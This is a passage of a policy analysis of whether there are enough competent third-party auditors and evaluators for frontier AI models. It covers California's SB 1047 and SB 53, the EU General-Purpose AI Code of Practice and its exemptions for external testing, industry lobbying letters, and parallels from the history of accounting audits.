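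In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to the House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. He argued that society should not wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it. The bill required only that developers use reasonable care in testing their models and taking precautions, and many leading developers had already promised the White House much the same. He added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July on managing the risks. Wiener also thought that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

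This is a reasonable answer to the call for delay, but it doesn't show that an outsider could tell a good test from a bad one. Gandhi did not discuss auditors, and he had no need to defend their ability because the House Democrats had not questioned it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, and his veto message did not mention audits or auditors (Newsom, 2024). He mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how people used them. He warned of a "false sense of security" because smaller models outside the bill might prove just as dangerous.

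Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". As examples of work he trusted, he cited the US AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and risk analyses by California's own agencies, both from outside the companies. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data. People who cite the veto as a verdict on auditors' competence are therefore reading that verdict into it.

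### What a builder knows about biology and cyber security

Building a model teaches people a great deal about the model, but much less about the dangers it might create. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. An evaluator who applies this test to biological weapons has to know things that training a language model doesn't teach, such as what an amateur could already learn from textbooks and search engines, and which laboratory steps people usually fail at.

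Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to grow a certain virus, and the model replies with a confident list of twelve steps. The engineer who trained the model can say whether the safeguards worked and whether a better prompt might produce a fuller answer, but not whether the procedure would succeed. A virologist sees at once that an essential step is missing. But he may not know that the model would have supplied it if he had rephrased the question, and he may report that the model is harmless. The evaluation needs both of them, and only the engineer's part draws on experience in building models.

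Developers have acknowledged that a company can't judge the risks of misuse from its knowledge of the model alone. Amodei told Newsom that Anthropic had based its warnings about misuse on its work with biodefense and cyber experts, and Kwon wanted federal security agencies to handle the risks from weapons.

Cybersecurity is closer to AI developers' everyday work, since their staff write software and protect their own systems. But people learn to break into a hospital's network by attacking networks. If a model steals a file from a simulated server, a security specialist has to judge whether the simulation was realistic and whether a real defender would have noticed the attack. A firm like Irregular can supply that knowledge without having trained a frontier model.

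Experience building models therefore helps most with elicitation, and developers can provide some of that help. The engineer with the unusual command format could tell the outside tester about it. She could also leave the company and take her experience to an outside testing body. Her sense of how much additional training would help is harder to write down. Researchers can investigate how large this advantage is by comparing test results with and without inside knowledge, but none of the eleven letters contains such a comparison.

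Taken literally, the claim also creates a practical problem. If only people who have built a frontier model can judge one, the possible auditors are a developer's rivals and people who have worked in the industry. A rival would learn trade secrets, and former staff might still own shares or hope to return. The rule would exclude many of the most independent candidates without ensuring that anyone on the team understood viruses. The SB 53 audit clause likewise did not require expertise in biology or any other field in which a model might do harm.

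## Too few qualified testers: the EU Code of Practice

A developer who complains that there are too few outside testers concedes that some are good. On this view, the good ones are fully booked, so developers face waiting lists, rising fees and unanswered calls for testers.

Even so, the number of qualified testers depends on how skilled a tester must be to qualify. Hardly anyone would qualify if a law required a doctorate in virology and five years of testing frontier models. If it required only a computer science degree, developers would have plenty of testers to choose from, but many would be bad at the job.

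The EU's Code of Practice allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators by excusing a developer from external testing if it searches for one and fails to appoint one.

### From the first draft to the final text

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify who should do the testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Code was meant to fill in such details. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) counts over 1,000 contributors from industry, universities, civil society and governments. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had urged developers to bring in outside experts.

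The first draft, which appeared on November 14, 2024, called for developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, and by "appropriate third-party evaluators". The testing was meant to make risk assessments more accurate and give people outside the company some assurance. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* asked who could test the most complex models and whether the AI Office had the expertise, questions the draft left open.

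The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) followed on December 19. It described what outside evaluators should receive from a developer on request: enough time, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access to the model. It also allowed assessors who are not EU citizens. Brundage called this the right decision in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A citizenship rule would have made any shortage of testers much worse, because the best-known testing bodies developed in Britain and the United States.

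The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 11, 2025) gave external assessment its own heading. It committed developers to "obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before putting a model on the market, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, developers also had to make it easier for outsiders to explore the model for risks. The commitment itself made no exception for a developer that could not find an assessor, though it left the details to a separate document.

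The final text of July 2025 moved the duty to an appendix. Developers must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own. This is narrower than the March wording, because a risk assessment can cover much that model tests do not, such as how likely an attacker is to try a certain method. The appendix also contains the exception for developers whose search for qualified evaluators fails.

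### Microsoft's submission to the German government

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page paper on the March draft, makes the shortage argument most directly. The paper carries no name or signature, but Germany's public lobbying register lists it as SG2504080025, with Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, as the registrant (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2025). The subsidiary sent it to Germany's economics ministry on April 8, 2025. This was nine days after the deadline for sending comments to the Code's drafters, but member states also had a say in the drafting.

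Microsoft wrote, without giving figures, that "expert external assessors of model-level systemic risks are few". It added that the science and standards of AI evaluation were at an early stage, and that people were still working out how to judge whether an external test is valid. It did not say that the existing assessors were bad at their work. It concluded that compulsory external assessment would use up limited resources for managing risk without a clear benefit.

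Microsoft also had a legal objection that doesn't depend on how many qualified assessors there are. It read Recital 114 as letting each developer choose between internal and external testing. On that reading, a Code requiring external tests would go beyond the Act.

Microsoft wanted the Code to call external assessment optional, and to encourage it only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models and the developer lacked the internal expertise to assess those risks but could find qualified assessors.

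The condition about internal expertise would have changed the purpose of the duty. A large developer with its own biosecurity team would rarely meet it, so the Code would rarely encourage that developer to bring in outside testers. This is defensible if testers are scarce, because they may do the most good at companies that can't test for themselves. But the condition treats outside testing only as a way to fill gaps in a developer's staff, so it would do nothing for customers and regulators who want an independent check on a well-staffed developer.

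The other two conditions closely resemble exemptions in the final Code, which apply if a developer's model is about as safe as an existing one or if the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Microsoft's proposal would have let a developer skip the external test without giving a reason, but the final Code requires the developer to explain to the AI Office why an exemption applies.

### Fewer testers or fewer qualifications?

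Microsoft also opposed set qualifications for evaluators. The March draft listed credentials, such as a PhD, for both external evaluators and developers' internal testing teams. Microsoft wanted the list for internal teams removed and the wording for external evaluators changed. It argued that no standards existed for measuring whether an evaluator was ready, and that a fixed list might exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. It also pointed out that in a large company, researchers may design a test while security engineers run it.

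The two requests are consistent in that relaxing the qualifications would make a shortage less severe. But if nobody has a standard for recognizing a qualified assessor, it is hard to know that there are few of them. Microsoft could reply that people in the field know who the experts are without a formal standard, which is probably true. In that case, a developer could use the same informal knowledge to choose an assessor.

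Two months earlier, Microsoft had sent the ministry a two-page paper on the December draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. Microsoft objected that giving evaluators ample time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access would go far beyond current norms, under which developers give selected assessors access on strict conditions. It suggested that the Code should recognize other kinds of external scrutiny after release, including outside research and bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who finds a flaw. The paper did not mention a shortage of qualified evaluators.

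Bug bounties would bring in people who would never work for a testing body, which is useful if testing bodies are small. But because participants choose what to look for, they may all look for the same easy flaws, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

A shortage of qualified testers is also a reason to give them better access and support, so that their time isn't wasted. Suppose an evaluator spends two of her four weeks fixing a broken connection to the model because the developer has assigned no engineer to help her. With an engineer's help, she could have tested two models in those four weeks.

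### What other companies and associations objected to

The trade associations' complaints were more general. Some technology industry bodies called the March draft's external risk assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, which does not name them. This is a complaint about cost and effort, since a test can be burdensome even when there are plenty of people to carry it out. In an open letter, twelve European digital associations called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and worried mainly about the amount of reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

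By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the final Code, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Microsoft may still have thought there were too few assessors, since a developer that expects to find none can sign the final Code and use the exemption. A developer could also decline to sign and show that it complies with the Act another way, although Soder and Prović expect that regulators would look at it more closely.

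### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The final wording, in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, requires outside evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk in question, to have technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and to meet the Code's rules on security and confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this text.

The appendix discusses credentials only in its section on evaluation teams in general, which combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests three kinds of evidence, any of which can be enough: a doctorate, recognized publications or equivalent experience; having designed a well-established test for the risk; or three years of work in a relevant field. In a new field, work or study in a neighboring one can count. A security specialist who has spent three years breaking into company networks could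 help test a model's ability to do the same, even without a doctorate or publications.

Requiring experience in model evaluation excludes more people, such as a university virologist who has never tested a model. The Code allows an evaluator to be an organization, so she could work with former AI engineers, but someone has to bring them together and set up the security protocols before a developer can appoint them.

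The Code's definition of independence shrinks the pool of evaluators further. An evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free from its control when drawing conclusions. A testing firm with twenty clients could lose any one of them and survive, while a firm that gets 60% of its revenue from one developer is clearly dependent on it. The Code doesn't specify where between these cases dependence begins. A strict reading could exclude some of the most experienced private firms from testing their best customers' models, since they gained their experience by working for developers. A loose reading would keep those firms in the pool but give customers and regulators less reason to trust the results.

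Developers must also give the evaluator access, information, computing power and time. The Code lists at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Developers may not store or analyze the evaluator's inputs or the model's responses without permission. Otherwise, a developer could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

### The exemption for similar models

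A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment that the Code requires. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The comparison has three parts. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on standard tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the developer can ignore small increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as in their safeguards, that would make the new one materially more dangerous. The developer has to leave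 a margin for measurement errors.

Suppose a developer has a large model that outsiders have tested thoroughly, and it now wants to release a smaller, cheaper version that scores lower on every test. If the smaller version has the same safeguards, it probably qualifies for the exemption. The developer's next flagship model will usually score higher than anything before it, so it probably won't qualify. The exemption therefore saves scarce testers for the releases that most need testing.

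However, the exemption allows a model that was on the market before the Code appeared to serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it. If the developer missed a dangerous ability in that model, it may miss the same ability in the new one, and the comparison will not reveal it. The exemption therefore works best when outsiders have tested the reference model well.

The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A new model that is much better at programming but no better at biology might need an outside evaluator for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of biological weapons.

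### The exemption for a failed search

The other exemption applies if developers "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators" after an early search. For a suitable search, the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. Developers must promptly notify the evaluators they identify. If they still can't appoint anyone, they must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

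The search takes twenty business days, or four weeks, and the tests take another four. A developer should therefore start searching at least eight weeks before it wants the results, and earlier if it needs time to negotiate a contract. A developer that publishes its call a month before the release will have no time left for testing, even if an excellent evaluator replies on the last day. The Code requires the search to be "early" but does not say how early.

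Even an honest search can have an ambiguous result. For example, a developer might plan a release for October 1, publish its call in early July, and receive replies from three organizations. The first has excellent testers, but they are busy until October 15. The second is available but has never handled confidential files. The third meets all the requirements but asks for twice the developer's budget.

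The developer could argue that it has failed to appoint anyone. Yet it could appoint the first organization by postponing the release for six weeks, or the third by paying more. It might also be able to help the second set up secure storage in time. The Code does not specify whether a developer has to do any of this. If the exemption covers every such case, a developer can skip the external test because of a shortage it could have resolved by spending some money or waiting a few weeks.

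The duty to allow for uncertainty is supposed to limit the damage. For example, if a developer's own tests put a model just below the level at which it would need stronger safeguards, and no outsider has checked the result, the developer might add the safeguards anyway. But the developer decides how much extra caution is appropriate, and one that is confident in its own staff will probably decide it needs very little.

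### Who judges whether a search has failed

A developer that finds no qualified evaluator initially judges for itself whether its search was adequate. It must then give its reasons to the AI Office in a Model Report, which describes how it has assessed and reduced a model's risks. A developer that does appoint an evaluator must also explain in the report why the evaluator is qualified.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it first supplies an interim report, which does not have to include the reasons for using an exemption. The public may therefore have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office learns that the developer's search for qualified testers failed.

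At that point the AI Office can ask for more information, such as the text of the call and the replies. According to Soder and Prović, if the Office finds a breach of the AI Act, the company can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases the Office can call for the model's removal from the market. But a fine requires a breach of the Act itself, and a poorly run search under a voluntary code is only indirect evidence of one.

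The public sees much less, because developers have to publish a summary of a Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but it doesn't have to say whether the developer looked for an outside evaluator. A developer could use the exemption for several models in a row without anyone outside the AI Office knowing, so it is hard to use the Code as evidence about the supply of evaluators. If developers had to publish their calls for evaluators and the number of qualified replies, the claim that there are few qualified evaluators would be easy to check.

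### Interface's alternative

The think tank interface had proposed a similar exemption during the last round of drafting. On March 20, 2025, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that the Code should require third-party assessments by default and exempt a developer only if it could find no qualified assessor in a four-week search. They accepted that the field was young. They expected the exemption to protect developers while that was the case, and the requirement to give new testing organizations enough certainty to enter the market. The argument over SB 53's later start date also centered on whether such a requirement increases the supply of auditors.

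Interface's version was stricter than the final Code because it had no exemption for similar models. Developers would have needed an outside assessment for every release unless they had searched for qualified testers and found none. That would have taken more of the testers' time, much of it on models that resembled their predecessors, so the final Code makes better use of the few testers available.

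Soder and Oueslati's proposal had a stronger way of determining who is qualified, because they wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors. The Office could then ask accredited organizations with the right expertise whether the developer had contacted them, when, and on what terms. Under the final Code, the developer decides who counts as qualified and then whether it has failed to find anyone. The AI Office can disagree, but it has no register of assessors to check the claim against.

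Soder and Oueslati cited the Digital Services Act as an earlier case of the EU imposing outside scrutiny on a young field. The act requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit every year. These audits check whether companies have met their legal obligations, so the comparison supports requiring compliance audits better than it supports requiring model evaluations.

### A rough estimate of the people needed

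Whether there are too few testers depends on how much testing the Code requires. All the inputs in the following rough calculation are assumptions. If eight developers, the number the Future of Life Institute compared on external testing in November 2025, each released five new models or major updates a year, there would be 40 releases. If each release took 12 outside testers one month, close to the Code's 20 business days, the testing would require 480 person-months a year, or 40 people working full-time.

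A yearly compliance audit would need fewer people. If ten people spent three months at each of the eight developers, the total would be 240 person-months, or a year's work for 20 full-time staff. Many of them could be ordinary auditors, so this figure is a poor estimate of the demand for people who can elicit dangerous capabilities.

The figure for model evaluation changes a great deal with the assumptions:

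| Assumption changed | Full-time testers needed |
|---|---|
| None: 8 developers, 5 releases each, 12 testers for a month | 40 |
| Only 2 of each developer's 5 releases need outside tests | 16 |
| 15 developers instead of 8 | 75 |
| Each test takes two months, including preparation and the report | 80 |
| A separate team of 12 for each of four risks | 160 |

The row with two releases shows how much work the exemption for similar models might save. The Code was written with 5 to 15 developers in mind, and 15 is the upper end of that range. The four risks are those the Code always requires developers to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A single team of 12 would have only three people per risk, which seems too few to test everything thoroughly.

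Demand for outside testers could also grow because the AI Act uses a computing threshold to define which models it covers. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. The Code's drafters cited estimates that there would be hundreds within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Otherwise, outside testers could spend much of their time on models far from the frontier.

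For comparison, the Code's authors wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, who would enforce rules and read reports as well as test models. Still, the basic estimate of 40 testers is less than half the target for this one unit of one regulator. A few organizations could employ that many testers between them if they could find the right people.

Qualified people may be hard to find. The statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the final Code described the market for outstanding technical talent willing to work in government as "extremely tight". It credited the UK AI Security Institute with recruiting leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using its own headhunters, paying unusually high government salaries and hiring quickly. It also expressed concern that the best candidates would go there instead of to Brussels. None of its authors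 was speaking for a developer, so the statement supports Microsoft's claim that experts are few. It also suggests that pay and slow hiring are part of the reason.

The timing of releases matters as well as the yearly total. Forty testers are enough for 40 releases a year only if the releases are spread evenly. If all eight developers release a model in the same month, they need 96 testers at once, and more than half of those positions will be empty. A few months later, some of the 40 may have no work. Developers often release models within weeks of a rival, so searches for testers could fail regularly even in a year with enough testers overall.

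Shortages may also be worse in some specialties. If each team of 12 needs two people who understand both virology and model testing, 40 releases a year require fewer than seven such people working full-time. If only four exist, about 40% of the biological tests will lack the specialists they need, however many good programmers are available. A developer could then truthfully say that it can't find a qualified evaluator for biological weapons. It couldn't say the same for cyberattacks, because a large security industry already trains people in the security half of the job.

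The shortage argument is therefore plausible for some risks and at busy times of the year. It is a good reason to excuse a developer that has searched seriously for a particular kind of tester and found none, but a weak reason to make external testing optional for everyone, as Microsoft proposed, because the shortage doesn't affect a developer that can find a qualified tester.

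## Whether auditors need more time: the deferred audit in SB 53

One version of the competence claim is that outside auditors will become good enough, but not by the date in the bill. Lawmakers can accommodate this version more easily than the others because they only have to change the date. It is also hard to refute, since nobody in 2025 can check how good auditors will be in 2030.

In SB 53, lawmakers deferred the audit requirement until 2030, which gave auditors more time to prepare. Opponents still objected, and lawmakers removed the clause within two months.

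### How the clause came to start in 2030

SB 53 had no audit requirement when it came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee thought the bill needed one, arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. Senator Wiener agreed to add a yearly compliance audit.

The committee also knew what objection it would face, because the same worry about the auditing market had come up over three other California bills. It described people who had commented on the state working group's draft report as uncertain about the "current availability and scalability of qualified third-party auditors". As evidence, it quoted a broader passage in which the working group listed immaturity, missing standards and trouble with access. Of these, only immaturity is likely to fade with time alone. Someone has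 to write the standards, and an evaluator who can't get access in 2026 may still be unable to get it in 2030. The clause addressed access by requiring developers to open their files to the auditor, but it set no standards for the audit and didn't assign anyone to write them.

The committee did not explain why it chose 2030. Its analysis does not estimate how many auditors the law would need, how many existed, or how long it takes to train one. The clause also had no checkpoint for moving the start date of January 1, 2030, depending on whether auditors were ready. By comparison, audits under SB 1047 would have begun 16 months after the Legislature passed it, and Illinois later chose 2028.

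Four years was probably more time than auditors needed to prepare for this audit. It covered only a handful of companies, and if the rough estimate above is right that a year's compliance audits at eight developers take about 20 full-time staff, the accounting and evaluation firms could together have trained that many people well before 2030.

### What the opponents wrote about the clause

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the clearest objection about timing. In an August 21 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it called SB 53's reliance on audits "premature". It acknowledged the delay but thought it "unclear" whether the field would be mature enough by 2030.

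Most of the association's reasons concerned standards. It wrote that businesses had few established procedures for choosing a reputable auditor and that auditors had no uniform set of standards to apply. It did not write that individual auditors lacked skill. It came closest when it called the audit ecosystem "not fully equipped to assure the performance of an AI system", but the clause only required the auditor to determine whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol.

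The association also doubted that an auditor could judge compliance when the bill defined terms such as "catastrophic risk" so vaguely. That criticism of the definitions is fair, but under the July amendments the developer would have set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described in its protocol how it tested for them. Much of the vagueness an auditor found would therefore have come from the developer, and the clause required the auditor to report it.

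"Unclear" is also a weak basis for what the association wanted, which was to drop the audit and have developers rely on internal impact assessments and other measures, such as those in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. The bill already delayed the audit until 2030. To justify dropping it, the association needed some reason to think that auditors would still not be ready by then, but all its evidence was about 2025. It said a mature field would have professional standards like those in accounting, but it did not propose requiring audits once such standards existed. One of its members is EY, an accounting firm that might have won some of the audit work.

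The Business Software Alliance separately objected that auditors might see trade secrets and consumers' personal information, and that giving them access to the AI system itself could create security risks. Delaying the audits could not address these concerns. The group also said the bill offered no protection for confidential information in the summary that auditors had to send to the Attorney General. That was an overstatement, because the amendments Wiener accepted in July exempted these summaries from public records requests and barred the Attorney General from revealing trade secrets in the yearly public report.

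The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 American companies, told Governor Newsom on August 12 that it had "major concerns" about SB 53's audits, including their feasibility, scope and privacy risks. It did not explain why they would be infeasible. In the same letter, it called the audit ecosystem "immature" when discussing SB 503, a bill on AI in health care, where it was also worried about the cost to hospitals. It may have thought the same of auditors for frontier models. It also counted audits among the problems with SB 1047, although its joint letter with SIIA asking Newsom to veto that bill had not mentioned auditors.

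The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet wrote jointly about SB 53 in July and again in September. They wrote the first letter before Wiener added the clause and the second after its removal, so neither reveals much about it. The parts that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted in September deal with the bill's scope, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties. In July the associations questioned the state's expertise rather than auditors'. They opposed letting bodies "without subject matter expertise" redefine which companies the law covered, a power that the bill gave to the Attorney General. Chamber of Progress also wrote before the amendment and complained about vague definitions and paperwork.

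### What the developers said

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he asked the governor to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request as quoted does not mention audits, but granting it would presumably have let OpenAI skip the audit in SB 53.

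If OpenAI had doubted that outsiders could audit its records in four years, the EU code was an odd alternative to propose. The code requires outsiders to evaluate a developer's riskiest models, with exemptions, and that takes more technical skill than the compliance audit California wanted in 2030. An agreement with a federal agency might have avoided this inconsistency, depending on its terms.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, after the audit clause was removed. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates" and did not mention audits. The endorsement does not show whether Anthropic would have supported the bill with the clause.

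The published letters are an incomplete record. Transformer reported that the industry was making its case mostly in Wiener's office, and less in public than it had the year before. The absence of Google, Meta and the others from the letters therefore doesn't show what they thought of the clause.

### "Virtually non-existent": the letter on AB 1018

The bluntest attack on auditors that summer concerned a different bill, AB 1018, which would have regulated automated systems that make or assist decisions about matters such as hiring, credit, housing and health care. It did not single out frontier models, and the "developers" it covered included public agencies and small businesses. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that added the audit to SB 53. AB 1018 would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2030.

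The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on August 13 on behalf of 23 organizations, among them insurers, staffing agencies, CCIA and TechNet. The coalition, which called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and developers "fully competent" to do their own assessments, thought there might be only one company able to provide the audits the bill required. It wrote that the five-year delay did not help because it merely "kicks" the coalition's concerns "down the road."

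Some of the coalition's concerns applied to audits at any date. It objected that audits would be expensive, duplicate work, and expose trade secrets to competitors or even foreign adversaries. An audit in 2030 would cost money and involve confidential files just as an audit in 2026 would, so a coalition with these objections had no reason to be satisfied with a later audit.

The shortage of auditors, by contrast, can change. The coalition predicted that a mandate would cause a surge in demand and let the few existing auditors charge inflated fees. But it was comparing demand in 2030 with the supply of auditors in 2025, and high fees attract competitors, particularly when the law gives them years of notice.

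The case that auditors need more time was stronger for AB 1018 than it would have been for SB 53. AB 1018 defined automated systems so broadly that it might have required yearly audits of thousands of products across the economy, and a new auditing industry could easily fail to grow fast enough to do them. SB 53 would have required one audit a year at each of a few very large companies.

The claim that developers are fully competent also supports the coalition's case less than it seems to. Developers may well know their systems best, as the coalition wrote, but it also noted that the auditor would only check whether the developer had complied with the law, not do the assessment. A company that is good at assessing its hiring software can still skip part of the assessment. The coalition replied that the Attorney General, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner could already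 enforce the law. They also know the software less well than its developer does, so the coalition objected to auditors but was willing to rely on other outsiders who knew less than the developer.

### How SB 53 lost its audit

Transformer reported in early September that legislators had removed the audit clause the week before. In its analysis for the September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which concerns. Opponents had by then complained about immature auditors, missing standards, trade secrets, privacy and feasibility. Any of these complaints could have been decisive, as could a general wish to keep Newsom from vetoing the bill as he had its predecessor.

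The other changes on that list have nothing to do with whether auditors are ready, which suggests that legislators were not responding only to doubts about auditors. Legislators also cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to update that definition.

Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and the committee noted that this left third parties such as red-teamers and auditors unprotected. An outside tester who discovered that a developer was ignoring its own safety framework would therefore have less protection under the bill than an employee in charge of safety.

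Without the audit, a large developer still has to publish its framework, follow it, and report how much it used outside evaluators. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own rules, but it has to find out first. Suppose a developer promises to repeat its tests for biological weapons risks every six months, then stops after the first year without saying so. An auditor would have asked for the missing results. Without an audit, the state may learn of the lapse only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong. Transformer concluded that the bill had become more "trust" than "verify", a reference to the working group's motto.

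New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause, though the California papers don't make clear when. In August the Consumer Technology Association still listed "problematic 3rd party audits" among the New York bill's faults. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated most of its July comparison of the two states' bills but left out the passage on audits. None of these papers explains why New York dropped its clause, so the reason may differ from California's.

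### Whether the duty or the auditors should come first

The argument about dates reflects a disagreement about how an auditing profession develops. The Business Software Alliance thought that standards and a mature profession were needed before anyone could rely on audits, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that the law could help create the profession. The committee said that a core function of government is to encourage markets that serve the public good "when economic forces do not support that market".

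To illustrate the committee's mechanism, suppose a firm would have to spend $3 million to train a team to audit frontier developers. If the duty takes effect, the team will bring in a profit of $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in all. If it doesn't, the team will earn nothing. Ignoring interest, the firm should train the team if it thinks the duty has more than a 30% chance of surviving. If no duty is planned, the firm will spend the money on something else, and opponents who say five years later that there are still no auditors will be right.

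The example also shows a weakness of a distant start date. A firm that can train its team in two years has no reason to begin before 2028, and the legislature might repeal the duty before then. A four-year delay may therefore lead to only two years of preparation. California dropped its clause within two months, so a sensible firm would think the next such duty less likely to survive, and might wait until it was almost in force to start training.

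Auditors also learn much of their job by auditing. If nobody audits a frontier developer before 2030, every team will be doing its first such audit that year. Voluntary reviews, such as METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, help, but only at companies that agree to them. Lawmakers could have required confidential trial audits from 2027 or so, with the reports going only to the developer and the state. Mistakes in these audits would mislead few people, because customers would not see the reports. This would have addressed the worry about false assurance better than waiting four years.

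The opponents are right that demand alone doesn't make people good at a job. If a deadline is close and penalties are high, developers will hire whoever is available. Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditing growing too fast. They consider a pool of auditors sufficient only if its members do good work, so a law that only increased the number of firms would not be enough. Still, the SB 53 audit was a modest start by their standards. It relied mainly on the developer's own records, which put it much closer to the lowest of their four levels of assurance than to the top two.

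### What happened in accounting

In accounting, the example that the software association chose, the duty to be audited came more than a decade before general auditing standards, the reverse of the order the association recommended. New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, so companies had auditors to hire when the Securities Act of 1933 required those selling securities to the public to provide audited accounts. But American accountants did not adopt a general set of auditing standards until the late 1940s.

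In between, in 1938, it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented nearly $20 million of its assets, including inventory in warehouses that did not exist. Price Waterhouse, one of the best-known audit firms, had missed the fraud. Its staff had followed the custom of the time and not gone to look at the inventory. The profession soon made physical checks of inventory a normal part of an audit.

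Both sides can use this history. Lawmakers did not wait for standards, and the audits they required showed what the standards had to include. But investors relied for years on accounts that a visit to a warehouse would have discredited. AI auditing is also less established than accounting was in 1933, when accountants had already been practising for decades. Today's accounting firms could bring similar experience to the compliance half of an AI audit, but would have to hire or train people for the technical half.

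A later American law shows that a deferred audit requirement may never take effect. In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required public companies to have an outside auditor report on their internal financial controls. The new oversight board for auditors had to write a standard for this work. Regulators approved it in 2004, and larger companies had to comply from that November. The early audits were expensive, and in 2007 the board replaced the standard with a simpler one. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

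The main complaint in that case was cost, and nobody doubted that auditors existed. Still, the case is a warning about deferral as a compromise. The larger companies had a firm date and got working audits, under an imperfect standard that the board could then improve. The smaller companies got more time, and their audits never happened. A fixed date for the largest AI developers, with a review of the standards after two or three years, would be closer to the approach that worked for the larger companies.

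### The cost of waiting until 2030

The best argument that 2030 was too late comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's own papers. Its background on frontier models cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much computing for training by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. It also cited a September 2024 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for the view that artificial general intelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, although Altman had written this about superintelligence, a more advanced stage. Two thousand days after the essay is March 2030, ten weeks after the first audits would have become due.

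Altman's remark is not much of a forecast, and the committee noted that some experts doubt such milestones are near. But lawmakers who took these figures seriously had to accept four years without a mandatory audit while models changed enormously. The committee warned against waiting for a disaster before holding developers to account, and thought earlier independent audits of the energy industry could have altered the course of climate change. That example is speculative and is little evidence of whether competent auditors were available at the time, but it illustrates that an audit can come too late to be of much use, however good the auditor has become.

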